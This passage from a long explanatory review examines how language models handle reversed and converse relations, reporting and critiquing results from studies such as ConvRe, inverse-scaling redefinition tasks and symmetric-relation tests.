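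Another limit is that the same phrase can have several continuations. When a number had two possible continuations in training, the model chose the desired one half the time, and when it had four, a quarter of the time. The title "Star-Spangled Banner", for example, appears 73 times in the Wikipedia article about the US national anthem, and only some mentions come just before the lyrics. Nwadike and colleagues therefore recommend having the model list the possible continuations before it chooses one.

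Researchers tested models on 50 well-known English texts, including nursery rhymes, songs and speeches. GPT-4 gave wrong lines from elsewhere in the anthem when asked directly for the line before "O say does that star-spangled banner yet wave". So did other large models, even when told to reason step by step. The researchers then asked for the lines surrounding the quoted one, and had the model find the preceding line in what it had written. With this method, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B found the preceding sentence in every text.

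For famous texts, a practical solution is to have the model write out the passage first. The answer is then in its context, so it doesn't have to retrieve anything backwards. People do something similar when they start at L to work out which letter comes before Q.

These results are weaker evidence for the theory about repeated phrases. Because the method succeeded on every text, they cannot show whether it works better for texts whose titles recur often. The researchers also did not remove the repeated phrases from a large model's training data to see whether recall got worse. They acknowledge that tracing what a model retrieves to particular phrases in its training data would take further work. The small-network experiments show that a loop in the training data is enough for a network to reach an earlier item, but not that large models rely on such loops when they recite the anthem.

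### Models that reason before they answer

A model that writes out its reasoning before it answers could take both steps by itself. For a famous poem, it could identify the work, recite the stanza and pick out the line, so it could answer correctly even if it can only recall the text forwards. To test for a backward link, the tester would have to forbid reasoning and ask for the line immediately.

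Invented facts are harder because the model has no stanza to recite. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on the fictional celebrities from 2023, with names before descriptions. They also trained it to reason about what it had learned, first on worked examples and then by rewarding correct answers. When given a description and asked for the name, the model did well above chance, but well below how it did with the facts in the prompt.

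The model used its reasoning to propose names and check each one by recalling what it had learned about that person, because it still could not go directly from the description to the name. This is the search in Bayes' rule on a small scale, over a few dozen people instead of 10³⁰ possible lines. While teaching the model the facts, the researchers also trained it to output random names from the dataset, because otherwise it would hardly ever have produced them. The remaining errors came largely from the model's unreliable checking of the names it proposed.

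Reasoning helped much more when the model could derive a reversed fact by combining several other training facts, as it sometimes could in a second dataset, about categories and their properties. In those cases it far outperformed a model trained on extra rewritten versions of the facts. The benefit also carried over to a set of facts on which the model had never practiced reasoning. When the model could only reverse a fact directly, it again fell well short of a model with the facts in its prompt.

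These findings fit those of Calderon and colleagues, who found that reasoning nearly closed GPT-5's gap between directions on Wikipedia facts. A well-known fact has many connections to other facts, so a model has several ways to find candidate answers and check them. The same is true of a line from a famous poem. It may not be true of a line from an obscure poem that appeared only a few times in the training data, because the model might be able to continue the line without being able to identify the poem.

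*GhazalBench* gives some reason to expect this, although it tests only the forward direction. When Kalhor and Yaghoobzadeh added two striking words from the missing verse to the prompt, GPT-5.2 did substantially worse on Hafez than with the first verse alone. Adding an explanation of the couplet's meaning raised its score from 44.5% to 51.6%, but paraphrasing the explanation brought the score back to 44.5%. The benefit seems to have come partly from wording that the explanation shared with the poem. A model's recall of a text can depend on particular words in a way that makes the text hard to recall in another direction.

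### How people compare

People also seem to find the previous line of a poem harder to recall than the next one, though Zhang and colleagues mention this only as common experience, without data. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that an average Chinese person with a middle-school education could supply the first character of an idiom more than 80% of the time, but they did not test anyone. These remarks make it likely that the asymmetry is not unique to language models, but they don't show whether it is as large in people. A novel is a poor basis for that comparison, since hardly any reader could recite two-thirds of *Pride and Prejudice* forwards.

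Psychologists measure backward recall with the reverse digit span, in which a person sees a series of digits and repeats them from last to first. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave this test and the forward version to 50 people and nine language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In the forward version, people recalled 6.88 digits on average, while every model recalled sequences of up to twenty. The models were also near-perfect in the reverse version, which is harder for people because they must rearrange the digits while holding them in mind.

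Reverse digit span tests the handling of material just seen, whereas asking for the line before a quoted one tests access to stored knowledge. The digits also stayed in the models' prompts, where the models could read them in any order, but disappeared from the participants' screens. The result therefore does not show that models are better than people at the kind of backward recall that fails with poems.

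Part of the study by Zhang and colleagues can cause the same confusion. After the 20 poems, they built an artificial recitation task for small transformers. The input was nine numbers, for example 45, 71, 28, 3, 64, 50, 39, 82, 28. The 3 is a marker, with 28 just before it and 64 just after. If the input ends in 28, the answer is 64, and if it ends in 64, the answer is 28. The networks generalized better in the forward direction with every amount of training data tested. This is a real directional difference, but both numbers are in the input, so its cause may differ from what keeps GPT-4 from recalling an earlier line.

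Models can also fail to reverse text in the prompt for reasons unrelated to the order in which they stored it. In a test from *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), GPT-4 received the words of a sentence in reverse order and had to restore the original. It succeeded 97% of the time when the original was a probable sentence, but only 53% when it was an improbable one. The task was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the probability of the output. Even 53% is far above the 0.8% GPT-4 scored the same year when it was given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice* and had to recall the one before it from memory.

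## Understanding a converse relation that is defined in the prompt

A prompt can define a relation to run the opposite way from usual. For instance, under the prompt's definition, the triple (x, has part, y) might mean "y has a part called x". To answer a question about that triple, the model only has to apply the definition, not recall anything, so a wrong answer is not a case of the reversal curse. The task is difficult because almost all the model's training text used "has part" the other way round.

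Most of the evidence comes from ConvRe, the benchmark in *An Investigation of LLMs' Inefficacy in Understanding Converse Relations*. Its scores are for models from 2023, so they are more useful for working out what goes wrong than for judging current models.

### The two tasks in ConvRe

ConvRe contains 1,240 triples from public knowledge graphs such as Wikidata and WordNet, a database of word meanings. The triples cover 17 relations, including "has part", "parent of", "made of", "owned by" and "athlete beat athlete". The researchers sampled 80 triples for each relation and removed unsuitable ones by hand, which left only eight for "side effect".

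They excluded symmetric relations such as "neighboring country", for which both answers would be correct. They also required both items in a relation to be the same kind of thing. This ruled out "native language", which links a person to a language, because a model could tell which item belongs where without reading the definition.

Both tasks are multiple-choice with two options, so guessing scores 50%. In Re2Text (relation to text), the model translates a triple into a sentence. Suppose the prompt defines (x, has part, y) as "y has a part called x" and then shows the incomplete triple (?, has part, hilt). Here x is the missing item and y is the hilt, so the hilt has a part called x, and the correct translation is "Find an entity that is a part of hilt." The wrong option asks for something that has a hilt as a part. That option would be correct under the usual definition, and its obvious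 answer is a sword.

In Text2Re, the model reads a sentence and chooses the relation that matches it. With the same definition, the sentence might be "Find an entity that has a part called hilt", and the choices (?, has part, hilt) and (hilt, has part, ?). The second is correct because the definition puts the part first.

### Word overlap as a shortcut

A model could do well on ordinary tests of this kind without using the definition. It could rely on what "has part" normally means, or choose the option that shares the most words with the prompt. Researchers call a rule like this a shortcut if it works on standard tests but fails on harder ones. ConvRe's designers suspected that models were using both shortcuts, so they varied the wording to check.

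These are the options for the hilt question in the two versions of Re2Text, following the prompts in the paper's appendix:

| Version | Correct option | Wrong option |
|---|---|---|
| Easier | Find an entity that is a part of hilt | Find an entity that possesses a specific component named hilt |
| Harder | Find an entity that hilt contains | Find an entity that has a part called hilt |

In the harder version, the wrong option repeats "has a part called" from the definition, while the correct one avoids the definition's wording. Both shortcuts now lead to the wrong answer. (An illustration in the paper shows a different easier version, in which the wrong option also repeats those words.)

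Paraphrasing should have the opposite effect in Text2Re, where it changes the question instead of the options. The original wording, "has a part called hilt", closely resembles the wrong triple, (?, has part, hilt). Changing it to "possesses a specific component named hilt" weakens the resemblance, so the paraphrased question should be easier.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the prompt contains no worked examples. OpenAI made text-davinci-003 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, Anthropic made the Claude models, and Google made the Flan-T5 models.

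| Model | Re2Text, usual definition | Re2Text, converse, easier | Re2Text, converse, harder | Text2Re, usual definition | Text2Re, converse, easier | Text2Re, converse, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 98.7 | 22.7 | 16.4 | 93.6 | 14.4 | 17.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 83.5 | 59.0 | 15.6 | 60.7 | 49.8 | 39.0 |
| text-davinci-003 | 85.4 | 55.8 | 23.7 | 83.8 | 39.9 | 34.8 |
| Claude 1 | 89.7 | 51.4 | 37.3 | 82.3 | 55.6 | 56.6 |
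| Claude Instant 1 | 65.7 | 36.8 | 52.3 | 87.2 | 33.1 | 26.2 |
| Flan-T5 XXL | 79.4 | 36.6 | 20.7 | 97.8 | 8.6 | 4.8 |
| Flan-T5 Base | 84.6 | 73.0 | 17.0 | 51.2 | 52.6 | 50.2 |

Flan-T5 Base is the clearest case of word matching: it apparently just chose the option worded most like the definition. Its scores of 84.6% and 73.0% on the first two versions of Re2Text suggest that it understood both definitions, but when the correct option was a paraphrase, its accuracy fell to 17.0% under the converse definition and to 25.2% even under the usual one.

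GPT-4 is different in that word overlap explains little of its failure. Paraphrasing the correct option under the usual definition lowered its score by only about five points, and more favorable wording made neither task much easier under the converse definition. The usual meaning of the relation probably had a stronger influence.

### Why larger models did worse

Accuracy under the converse definition generally fell as models grew. The five sizes of Flan-T5 show this most clearly on Text2Re, in the harder version:

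| Definition | Small | Base | Large | XL | XXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 50.1 | 51.2 | 77.3 | 90.6 | 97.8 |
| Converse | 49.5 | 50.2 | 21.2 | 17.8 | 4.8 |

The larger models learned what the relations usually mean and applied that meaning whatever the definition. They did not lose an ability that the two smallest models had, because those models were guessing under both definitions. The paper similarly attributes the trend to larger models' stronger expectations from training, which conflict with the task. The trend did not hold for the Claude models in three of the four versions, where Claude 1 beat the smaller Claude Instant on converse definitions.

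### Hints, examples and step-by-step reasoning

The researchers tried warning the models that the definition might be unconventional, ending the prompt with "Look out for the ORDER of the entities in the instruction!" On the harder version of Re2Text, this raised GPT-4's accuracy from 16.4% to 28.8%. On Text2Re, it barely helped GPT-4 and lowered Claude 1's score from 56.6% to 47.7%.

Worked examples helped GPT-4 little unless they included reasoning. In one example, (x, works for, y) is defined as "y works for x", and the question is about (?, works for, Anthony Fauci). The reasoning provided is that x is the unknown and Fauci is y, so the definition becomes "Fauci works for x" and x is his employer. The table gives results on the harder versions, with GPT-4 scored on a sample of 328 triples.

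| Model | Task | No examples | Three examples | Three examples with a hint and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Re2Text | 15.5 | 22.9 | 93.0 |
| GPT-4 | Text2Re | 17.1 | 18.3 | 52.7 |
| text-davinci-003 | Re2Text | 23.7 | 17.1 | 73.3 |
| text-davinci-003 | Text2Re | 34.8 | 53.1 | 69.4 |
| Claude 1 | Re2Text | 37.3 | 40.9 | 84.0 |
| Claude 1 | Text2Re | 56.6 | 17.7 | 34.4 |

GPT-4's jump to 93.0% on Re2Text is strong evidence that it could work with a converse definition. The definition had been in the prompt all along, but GPT-4 needed to write out the substitution before answering. This test combined the hint with the reasoning, so their effects are hard to separate, but the hint alone had helped much less.

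Text2Re remained difficult even with reasoning. GPT-4 was close to chance, and Claude 1 did worse with examples than without them. Evidently, a model that could follow a definition from triple to sentence could not necessarily follow it in the other direction.

### Misunderstanding the converse or failing to override a word

A model that did not understand converse definitions at all would guess and be right about half the time. A score of 4.8% requires a consistent preference for the wrong answer, so it is more likely that the model failed to override the usual meaning than that it failed to understand the definition.

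Adding a model's scores under the two definitions gives a rough check of whether it follows them. A model that follows every definition would total 200. One that always follows the usual meaning would total 100, because each answer that is right under the usual definition is wrong under the converse one. A model that guesses would also total 100, with 50 under each definition. On the harder version of Text2Re, Flan-T5 XXL totals 103 and GPT-4 totals 111, so both behaved almost as if the definition were not there.

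The best test of the override explanation is an experiment in the paper's appendix that removes the familiar word. The researchers replaced names such as "has part" with "relation R", which has no usual meaning, and repeated the test on the sample of 328 triples. These are the results for Text2Re, with the question in its original wording:

| Model | Familiar name, usual definition | Familiar name, converse | "Relation R", usual definition | "Relation R", converse |
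|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 93.9 | 15.5 | 94.5 | 51.2 |
| Claude Instant 1 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 78.0 | 80.8 |
| Claude 1 | 80.5 | 61.6 | 50.6 | 85.7 |
| Flan-T5 XXL | 97.6 | 1.0 | 84.1 | 25.3 |

Claude Instant fits the override explanation well. When a neutral name replaced the familiar one, it followed definitions in both directions about 80% of the time. Claude 1 also seems to have improved on converse definitions, but it lost more on usual ones than it gained, so its total fell from 142 to 136. The neutral name changed which answer Claude 1 favored but did not make it better at following definitions.

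GPT-4's results support the explanation only in part. With the new name, GPT-4 no longer strongly preferred the wrong answer, but it scored only at chance on the converse definition. It scored 94.5% with the same name and the usual definition, so the original name's meaning was not the only obstacle. One possible cause is that triples conventionally put the subject first, whatever the relation is called. Another is that ConvRe's triples are real facts, so the usual reading makes sense and the converse one often does not. For example, a hilt does not have a sword as a part. Triples about invented objects would remove the second cause.

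Accuracy also depended heavily on the relation. On the harder version of Re2Text, GPT-4 scored 71% and Claude 1 scored 100% for "hypernym" (a broader term), while GPT-4 scored 16.4% overall. This may be because "hypernym" has no fixed direction in a triple, so a model has a weaker default reading to override. (Sword, hypernym, weapon) could mean that the hypernym of "sword" is "weapon" or, wrongly, that "sword" is a hypernym of "weapon".

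### Redefined words in newer models

Models fail similarly when a prompt changes a word's meaning without reversing a relation, which further supports the override explanation. One task in *Inverse Scaling* (2023) redefines π as 462 and asks for its first digit, with "4" and "3" as the options. All the model families did better than chance at their smallest size, but more than half were at or below chance at their largest. *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (2023) describes a programming task that is closer to a converse. The prompt swaps the names of two Python functions, "len" and "print", so the correct way to print the length of x becomes len(print(x)). Larger models preferred the usual order, which was now wrong.

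The best recent models have largely overcome the simplest form of this problem. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, gave three models 1,244 questions from the *Inverse Scaling* task. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used the meaning stated in the prompt 99.8% of the time and GPT-5.6 Terra 95.0%, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash only 63.0%. Without the redefinition, both OpenAI models used the ordinary meaning on about 98% of the questions. They therefore still defaulted strongly to ordinary meanings, but a definition in the prompt could override that default.

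These results make it unlikely that GPT-6 Astra would repeat GPT-4's scores on ConvRe, but they don't rule it out. Replacing π with 462 is a single substitution, whereas a converse definition requires the model to keep track of two places in a triple. Results on harder redefinitions are less encouraging. *Pitfalls of Scale* (Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025) assigned new values to physical constants and units, and found that larger models did worse and were more confident in their wrong answers. *When Models Ignore Definitions* (Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues, February 2026) reported that three frontier models kept reverting to the standard meanings of logic operators that the prompt had redefined.

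Even a redefinition that works can be fragile. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (Goworek and Dubossarsky, 2026) tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5 14B on 870 ordered pairs of words. In its example, the prompt tells the model to interpret "letter" as "mouse" and then to complete "The cat chased the tiny gray". Across all pairs, such instructions raised the average probability of the substitute word (here "letter") from 0% to 59%. But adding a single ordinary sentence after the instruction, such as one about a mouse eating crumbs, made the original word the more likely completion again. Other text in the prompt can therefore weaken a definition's effect, and in ConvRe that text includes an answer option that uses the relation in its normal sense.

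### Direction in ordinary sentences

Models can also get the direction wrong when every word keeps its usual meaning, much as some image generators ignore which role a prompt gives to each person. Efeoglu and Paschke (August 2026) tested this in *Analysis of Inverse Relation Directionality in Large Language Models*, using 5,457 examples built from two datasets, FewRel and TekGen. In one example, the sentence mentions "Niels Bohr and his son Aage". The model has to choose "child", "father" or an unrelated relation for the direction from Aage to Niels Bohr, and separately for the direction from Niels Bohr to Aage.

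The table gives macro-F1 scores on FewRel, as percentages, for five open models with about 3 to 8 billion weights. "Head to tail" and "tail to head" are the two directions of the question. F1 combines how often a model is right when it gives a label with the share of that label's true cases it finds. Macro-F1 averages F1 over the labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones.

| Model | Head to tail | Tail to head | Head to tail, with descriptions | Tail to head, with descriptions |
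|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.7 | 67.3 | 47.3 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 37.7 | 52.9 | 32.0 | 67.5 |
| Flan-T5 XL | 36.6 | 47.7 | 40.2 | 48.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.9 | 2.7 | 24.9 | 69.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.3 | 2.0 | 14.4 | 11.8 |

On average, the models did better from tail to head, and the difference was statistically significant. There was no such difference on TekGen with the original names. When Efeoglu and Paschke replaced the names in TekGen with XXX and YYY, the models did significantly better from head to tail. The models were therefore not consistently better in one direction. The significance tests treat results from the same five models as separate observations, which probably makes the gaps look more certain than they are.

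Replacing names with placeholders also shows how much the models relied on knowing the people involved. On FewRel, this lowered the average score by four to five points, so familiarity helped a little but cannot explain most of the correct answers.

A more serious problem is that the answer key can contradict the prompt. In the Bohr example, the key gives the relation from Aage to Niels as "child", because Aage is the child of Niels. But some versions of the prompt include a Wikidata description in which "child" means that the *subject* has the object as a child. With Aage as the subject, this would make Niels his son, so the correct label would be "father". A model that followed the description would get no credit. If other questions have the same conflict, some of the low scores reflect confusion about what the labels mean rather than a misreading of the sentence. Without descriptions,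 Qwen2.5 and Mistral score near zero, far below chance, which could be because they consistently read the labels the other way or answer in the wrong format.

### Two dictionary definitions in both orders

*Evaluating Semantic Relation Knowledge through Bidirectional Relation Prediction from Gloss Pairs* (Cao, Nohejl and Yanaka, October 2026) tests whether a model can identify the relation between two words from their dictionary definitions alone. The model is given the two definitions, without the words they define, in one order and then in the other. When the definition of "bird" comes before that of "animal", the correct answer is that the second is a broader term (a hypernym). When the order is reversed, the correct answer is that the second is a narrower term (a hyponym). The other options are that the second is a whole containing the first (a holonym), a part of it (a meronym) or its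 opposite (an antonym).

The researchers tested 17 models on 3,069 pairs of meanings, with definitions in English, Greek, Romanian, Turkish and Japanese. A model got credit only if both answers were correct. Without examples, GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest average F1 score, 0.48 out of 1. Random answers scored 0.09, and a small classifier trained on this kind of data scored 0.35. Five worked examples did not reliably help, and GPT-5.6 Luna's score fell to 0.33 with them.

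The table shows how the answers divided, averaged across the models, when the prompt contained no examples. "Consistent" means that the two answers were converses of each other, as "broader" and "narrower" are.

| Relation | Both correct | One correct | Both wrong but consistent | Both wrong and inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposites | 50% | 21% | 1% | 28% |
| Broader and narrower terms | 22% | 39% | 13% | 27% |
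| Wholes and parts | 3% | 18% | 27% | 52% |

Most errors on wholes and parts are not about direction. When a model's two answers were consistent but wrong, it had usually mistaken the whole for a broader category or the part for a narrower one. For example, it might treat "wheel" as a kind of car instead of a part of one.

Direction matters most for broader and narrower terms. In 68% of the cases where the models got exactly one of the two orders right, they had given the same label in both orders. Cao and colleagues interpret this as a sign that models treat an asymmetric relation as if it were symmetric.

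A simpler explanation for at least some of these errors is that the models favor one label. Because each pair appears in both orders, "broader" and "narrower" should each be the correct answer about 38% of the time. Yet Qwen3.5 122B answered "narrower" 68% of the time, and two smaller models did so more than 80% of the time. A model that favors one label will often repeat it when the order changes, even if it does not treat the relation as symmetric. The averages also include models that rarely gave a valid answer. Without examples, Gemma 4 12B gave one only 19% of the time, and the researchers counted the rest of its responses as wrong.

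The technical vocabulary does not seem to have caused the poor results. In a preliminary test, Gemma 4 26B was correct 43.4% of the time with terms like "hypernym" and 43.7% with plain descriptions. A more important limitation is that the models had to answer with a single digit, with reasoning switched off. Cao and colleagues did this to keep reasoning ability from affecting a test of knowledge, but reasoning and a hint together had greatly improved GPT-4's results on one of the ConvRe tasks. The scores therefore measure immediate answers, and may be much lower than the models would achieve if they could work through both orders first. The study did not test people, so how hard the task is for them is unclear.

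## Symmetric relations such as spouse and sibling

If Lisa Simpson is a sibling of Bart Simpson, then Bart is a sibling of Lisa. Reversing this fact takes no new vocabulary, whereas reversing "Daphne is Cora's mother" requires the word "child". Symmetric relations are therefore a strict test of reversal. If a model can complete "Lisa Simpson is a sibling of" but not "Bart Simpson is a sibling of", the reason cannot be that it never learned the converse term.

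However, a model that over-reverses, treating every relation as symmetric, will still pass.

The inference has two premises and a conclusion:

1. "Sibling of" is symmetric.
2. Lisa is a sibling of Bart.
3. Therefore, Bart is a sibling of Lisa.

When a model has to answer from stored knowledge, a wrong answer could have any of three causes. The model may not have learned the rule in line 1, it may have learned the fact in line 2 but be unable to recall it from Bart's name, or it may have both but fail to combine them. If the prompt contains line 2, the test checks only whether the model knows the rule and can apply it.

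### Scores on stored facts

*Rethinking Language Models as Symbolic Knowledge Graphs* tests stored facts and uses Lisa and Bart as its example. Its triples come from T-REx, a dataset that matches Wikidata facts with Wikipedia abstracts. The researchers counted a relation as symmetric if it had at least 50 triples and at least half of them held in both directions in the data. They counted it as asymmetric if it had at least 25 triples and at least half of them held in one direction only. They looked for inverses in a similar way, as pairs of relations that link the same two things in opposite orders. This produced 11 symmetric relations, 90 asymmetric ones and 116 that belong to inverse pairs.

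The models had to fill in the name at the end of a sentence such as "Lisa Simpson is a sibling of". The researchers tried several paraphrases of each sentence and kept the best answer. Let a be 1 if the model completes the original statement correctly and 0 if it does not, and let b be the same for the reversed statement. The scores are then:

| Type of relation | Reversed statement | Score |
|---|---|---|
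| Symmetric | Same relation, names swapped | (a and b) / (a or b) |
| Asymmetric | Same relation, names swapped (now false) | a and not b |
| Inverse | Inverse relation, names swapped | (a and b) / (a or b) |

For Lisa and Bart, the symmetric score is 1 if the model gets both names right and 0 if it gets only one. If it gets neither, the formula gives 0/0, so the pair provides no evidence about symmetry. These are the average scores, as percentages, when only the model's top answer counts:

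| Model | Symmetric | Asymmetric | Inverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 11.9 | 7.0 | 18.1 |
| RoBERTa | 8.5 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| T5 | 8.3 | 2.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-3 | 7.3 | 13.1 | 14.7 |
| GPT-4 | 38.2 | 21.8 | 15.3 |

GPT-4's score of 38.2% is far below the 100% that a model would get if it always applied symmetry. But the score does not show whether knowing one direction helped GPT-4 with the other, unless we also know how often it got a single direction right. For example, a model that got each direction right 55% of the time, with success in one independent of success in the other, would get both right for about 30% of pairs and at least one right for about 80%, which also gives a score of about 38%.

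Sibling questions can also, again, have more than one correct answer. Bart has two sisters, for example, but the scoring may count only Lisa as correct. This problem is less common with "spouse of" because most people have one spouse at a time.

The smaller models' scores may depend on very few pairs. T5's 8.3%, for instance, could be one success in twelve. BERT's lead over GPT-3 is a little more secure because it persisted when the models had five guesses, with BERT scoring 33.0% and GPT-3 25.8%.

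The other two columns are weaker evidence about direction. A model gets no credit on an asymmetric relation if it does not know the original fact, so GPT-4's 21.8% could reflect poor recall, over-reversal or both. The inverse score is weaker because the automatic selection did not always find true converses. For example, it paired "instance of" with "has part", but if Rex is an instance of a dog, it does not follow that dogs have Rex as a part. The scores of 38.2% and 15.3% therefore do not show that GPT-4 found converse words harder than symmetric relations.

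### A missing rule or the wrong order

Zhu and colleagues' experiment on invented families also covered symmetric relations such as "friend" and "spouse", which makes it possible to separate the rule from the order of the names. The training text gave both directions for some people, so that the models could learn the rules, and only one direction for others, such as "A is the spouse of B".

Two questions about such a couple have very different requirements:

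| Question | Answer | Needs the symmetry rule? | Order of names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the spouse of B? | A | No, the text states it | Reversed |
| Who is the spouse of A? | B | Yes | As in training |

Under suitable training, the models correctly answered more than 95% of questions of the second kind, which require a logical inference. On questions of the first kind, which ask for a fact the models had read but begin from the other name, they peaked at around 50% across all the relations between people. If the models' problem were the rule, the second kind would have been harder.

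Symmetric relations and inverse pairs also gave similar results whenever the names were in the same order, so the converse word was not the main obstacle. The pattern was similar for marriages described with two different words, "husband" and "wife". In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026), a model trained only to name each woman's husband scored zero when asked to name each husband's wife. Adding training questions about "the wife of Alice's husband", whose answer is Alice, raised accuracy to nearly 50%. These questions never include the husband's name, so they do not give the model the reversed fact.

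Zhu and colleagues also tested the rule on new people by putting the fact in the prompt, as in "A is the friend of B. B is the friend of". GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, completed 8% of these correctly before extra training, 38% after training on 30,000 invented sets of facts, and 99% after 50,000. In a model trained from scratch on 10,000 sets, varying the wording raised accuracy from 18.7% with one wording per set to 97.0% with ten.

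These scores are weaker evidence than they appear that the models understood symmetry, because a model could get every such question right by giving the other name in the prompt. The same shortcut gives the right answer to "A is the father of B. B is the son of". Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that shallow matching could solve some of the questions. A stricter test would include "A is the father of B. B is the father of", where A is the wrong answer.

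### A celebrity and a little-known spouse

Differences in fame complicate tests that use real marriages and families. Suppose a film star, Vera Lund, is married to a dentist, Paul Reyes. If a model can name Lund's husband but not Reyes's wife, the cause could be the order of the names in articles about her, or the model may barely recognize the name "Paul Reyes".

The test of OLMo 2 by He and colleagues shows how large this effect can be for four symmetric relations. They asked each question, such as "Is Vera Lund married to Paul Reyes?", with up to 36 combinations of alternative names, and counted a fact as recognized if the model answered yes to any version.

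The table gives the percentage of facts that the version with 32 billion weights recognized. In every case, the famous name occurs at least 100,000 times in the training data. The columns differ in how often the other name occurs and in which name comes first.

| Relation | Under 1,000, famous name first | Under 1,000, famous name second | 10,000–100,000, famous name first | 10,000–100,000, famous name second |
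|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spouse | 70.9 | 45.0 | 75.2 | 66.2 |
| Sibling | 78.6 | 67.5 | 84.3 | 83.6 |
| Twinned town | 17.6 | 11.0 | 23.8 | 18.0 |
| Shared border | 14.7 | 14.1 | 50.7 | 48.5 |

Starting with the celebrity made a 26-point difference when the spouse was obscure and a 9-point difference when the spouse was fairly well known. When both names were very frequent, the model recognized 66.6% of marriages in one order and 67.3% in the other, a difference that could easily be chance.

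The pattern did not hold for shared borders, where Llama 3.1 8B recognized 46.0% of the facts when the little-known place came first and 41.2% when it came second. This may be because descriptions of small places often name the place first and then its larger neighbors.

He and colleagues suspect that frequent names tend to come first because they are often the subjects of sentences, in which case the effect of fame would partly be an effect of word order. But they counted how often each name occurred, not how often the two names occurred together in each order, so their data cannot confirm this. The test also contained only true facts, so the same gap could also arise if a model is more likely to say yes when a question begins with a familiar name. Asking about false marriages in both orders would show whether it is.

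Obscure names may also partly explain why GPT-4.1 often gives spouse and sibling facts in only one direction. *GPTKB v1.5* (2025) reports that this asymmetry is common in GPTKB, a database researchers built by prompting the model for facts. According to *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (2025), only 23% of the database's sibling facts and 16% of its spouse facts appear in both directions. To test whether GPT-4.1 could supply the missing facts when asked, the auditors took 100 marriages recorded in one direction and asked for the other. The model gave the right spouse 9% of the time, no answer 13% of the time, and a wrong answer the rest of the time.

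The audit tested whether GPT-4.1 could recall a name, which does not support its conclusion that the model cannot judge whether a relation is symmetric. The model may know that marriage is mutual and still be unable to name an obscure person's spouse. The 100 marriages were also harder than average by design, because the database lacked the reverse of each one. And GPT-4.1 had supplied the original facts, so if it invented some of the marriages, those questions had no correct answer.

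### Opposites and synonyms compared with people

Antonyms and synonyms are symmetric relations between ordinary words, which makes them a useful contrast to pairs of a celebrity and an unknown person. If "ascent" is the opposite of "descent", then "descent" is the opposite of "ascent". *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Semantic Relation Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2024) tested six models and 48 people on both relations and had them complete sentences such as "an ascent is the opposite of a". Four people answered each sentence with up to five words each, and the researchers pooled their answers.

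Their symmetry measure gives a pair of words 1 point if each word is among the top five answers for the other, and 0 points otherwise. They averaged this over several wordings and over all the pairs:

| | Opposites | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| BERT-large | – | 0.28 |
| RoBERTa-large | – | 0.27 |
| Llama 3 8B | – | 0.21 |

The dashes mark scores that the study's main text does not mention specifically. People scored 0.65 on synonyms, so 1 is not a realistic target. Many words have several synonyms, and the expected one may not be among the top five.

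This score includes pairs that the model fails in both directions, which the 2023 score leaves out. It therefore falls when vocabulary is poor, even if direction makes no difference. People gave a correct opposite as their first answer 90% of the time, compared with 57% for the best model, so much of their lead in symmetry could come from knowing more opposites.

Word frequency does not seem to explain the results. Cao, Yamada and colleagues found that the symmetry scores correlated only weakly with the average frequency of the two words and with the difference between their frequencies. Fame is therefore a poor general explanation for failures on symmetric relations, although the words in this study were all fairly common, so their frequencies may not have differed enough to produce the effect seen with spouses.

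The models may do better on opposites mainly because opposites often appear side by side, in phrases such as "day or night", so a model can learn to associate them in either order. Given the sentence "an answer is similar to a", five of the six models ranked "question" as the most likely next word, while people answered "response", "reply" and "solution". A model that gives "question" whatever relation the sentence names will do well on a symmetry test for opposites without distinguishing opposites from other related words.

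### Treating every relation as symmetric

Kassner and colleagues found the same confusion in 2020. They tested BERT and RoBERTa on real opposites, and the answers were consistent in both directions in 179 of 250 cases. But when the researchers changed the sentence to "is the same as", the models often still gave opposites, as in "high is the same as low".

Shared borders gave an even better result, with 152 consistent answers out of 154. Here memorization is a likely explanation, because an encyclopedia article on a country usually lists its neighbors. A model that has read both that Ecuador borders Peru and that Peru borders Ecuador does not need to infer one from the other.

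To rule out memorization, Kassner and colleagues trained BERT from scratch on invented facts. In the first experiment, BERT reversed nearly everything. They then added relations that came with evidence against symmetry. If e was related to f, then f was related to a third entity, g, and never back to e. An everyday example is "Ann is Ben's parent" and "Ben is Carl's parent."

BERT learned the new training facts perfectly, but it treated only 14.85% of unseen facts as non-symmetric and wrongly reversed the other 85.15%. In the same kind of experiment with pairs of inverse relations, its accuracy on unseen inverse facts fell from 87% to 17% once the data included evidence that the individual relations were not symmetric.

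The rate of 85.15% is the clearest measurement of over-reversal, but it comes from a small model trained on meaningless symbols. The researchers caution that a model might learn the distinction from millions of examples of each relation. They also note that nearly all English verbs describe asymmetric relations, so a person encountering a new verb would probably assume that it does not reverse, whereas BERT treated new relations as reversible.

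Apparent over-reversal can also be an artifact of the data. In the GPTKB database, "founder" looks like a symmetric relation because an automatic step merged "founder" with "founder of". The model may have given the correct direction for each relation before they were merged.

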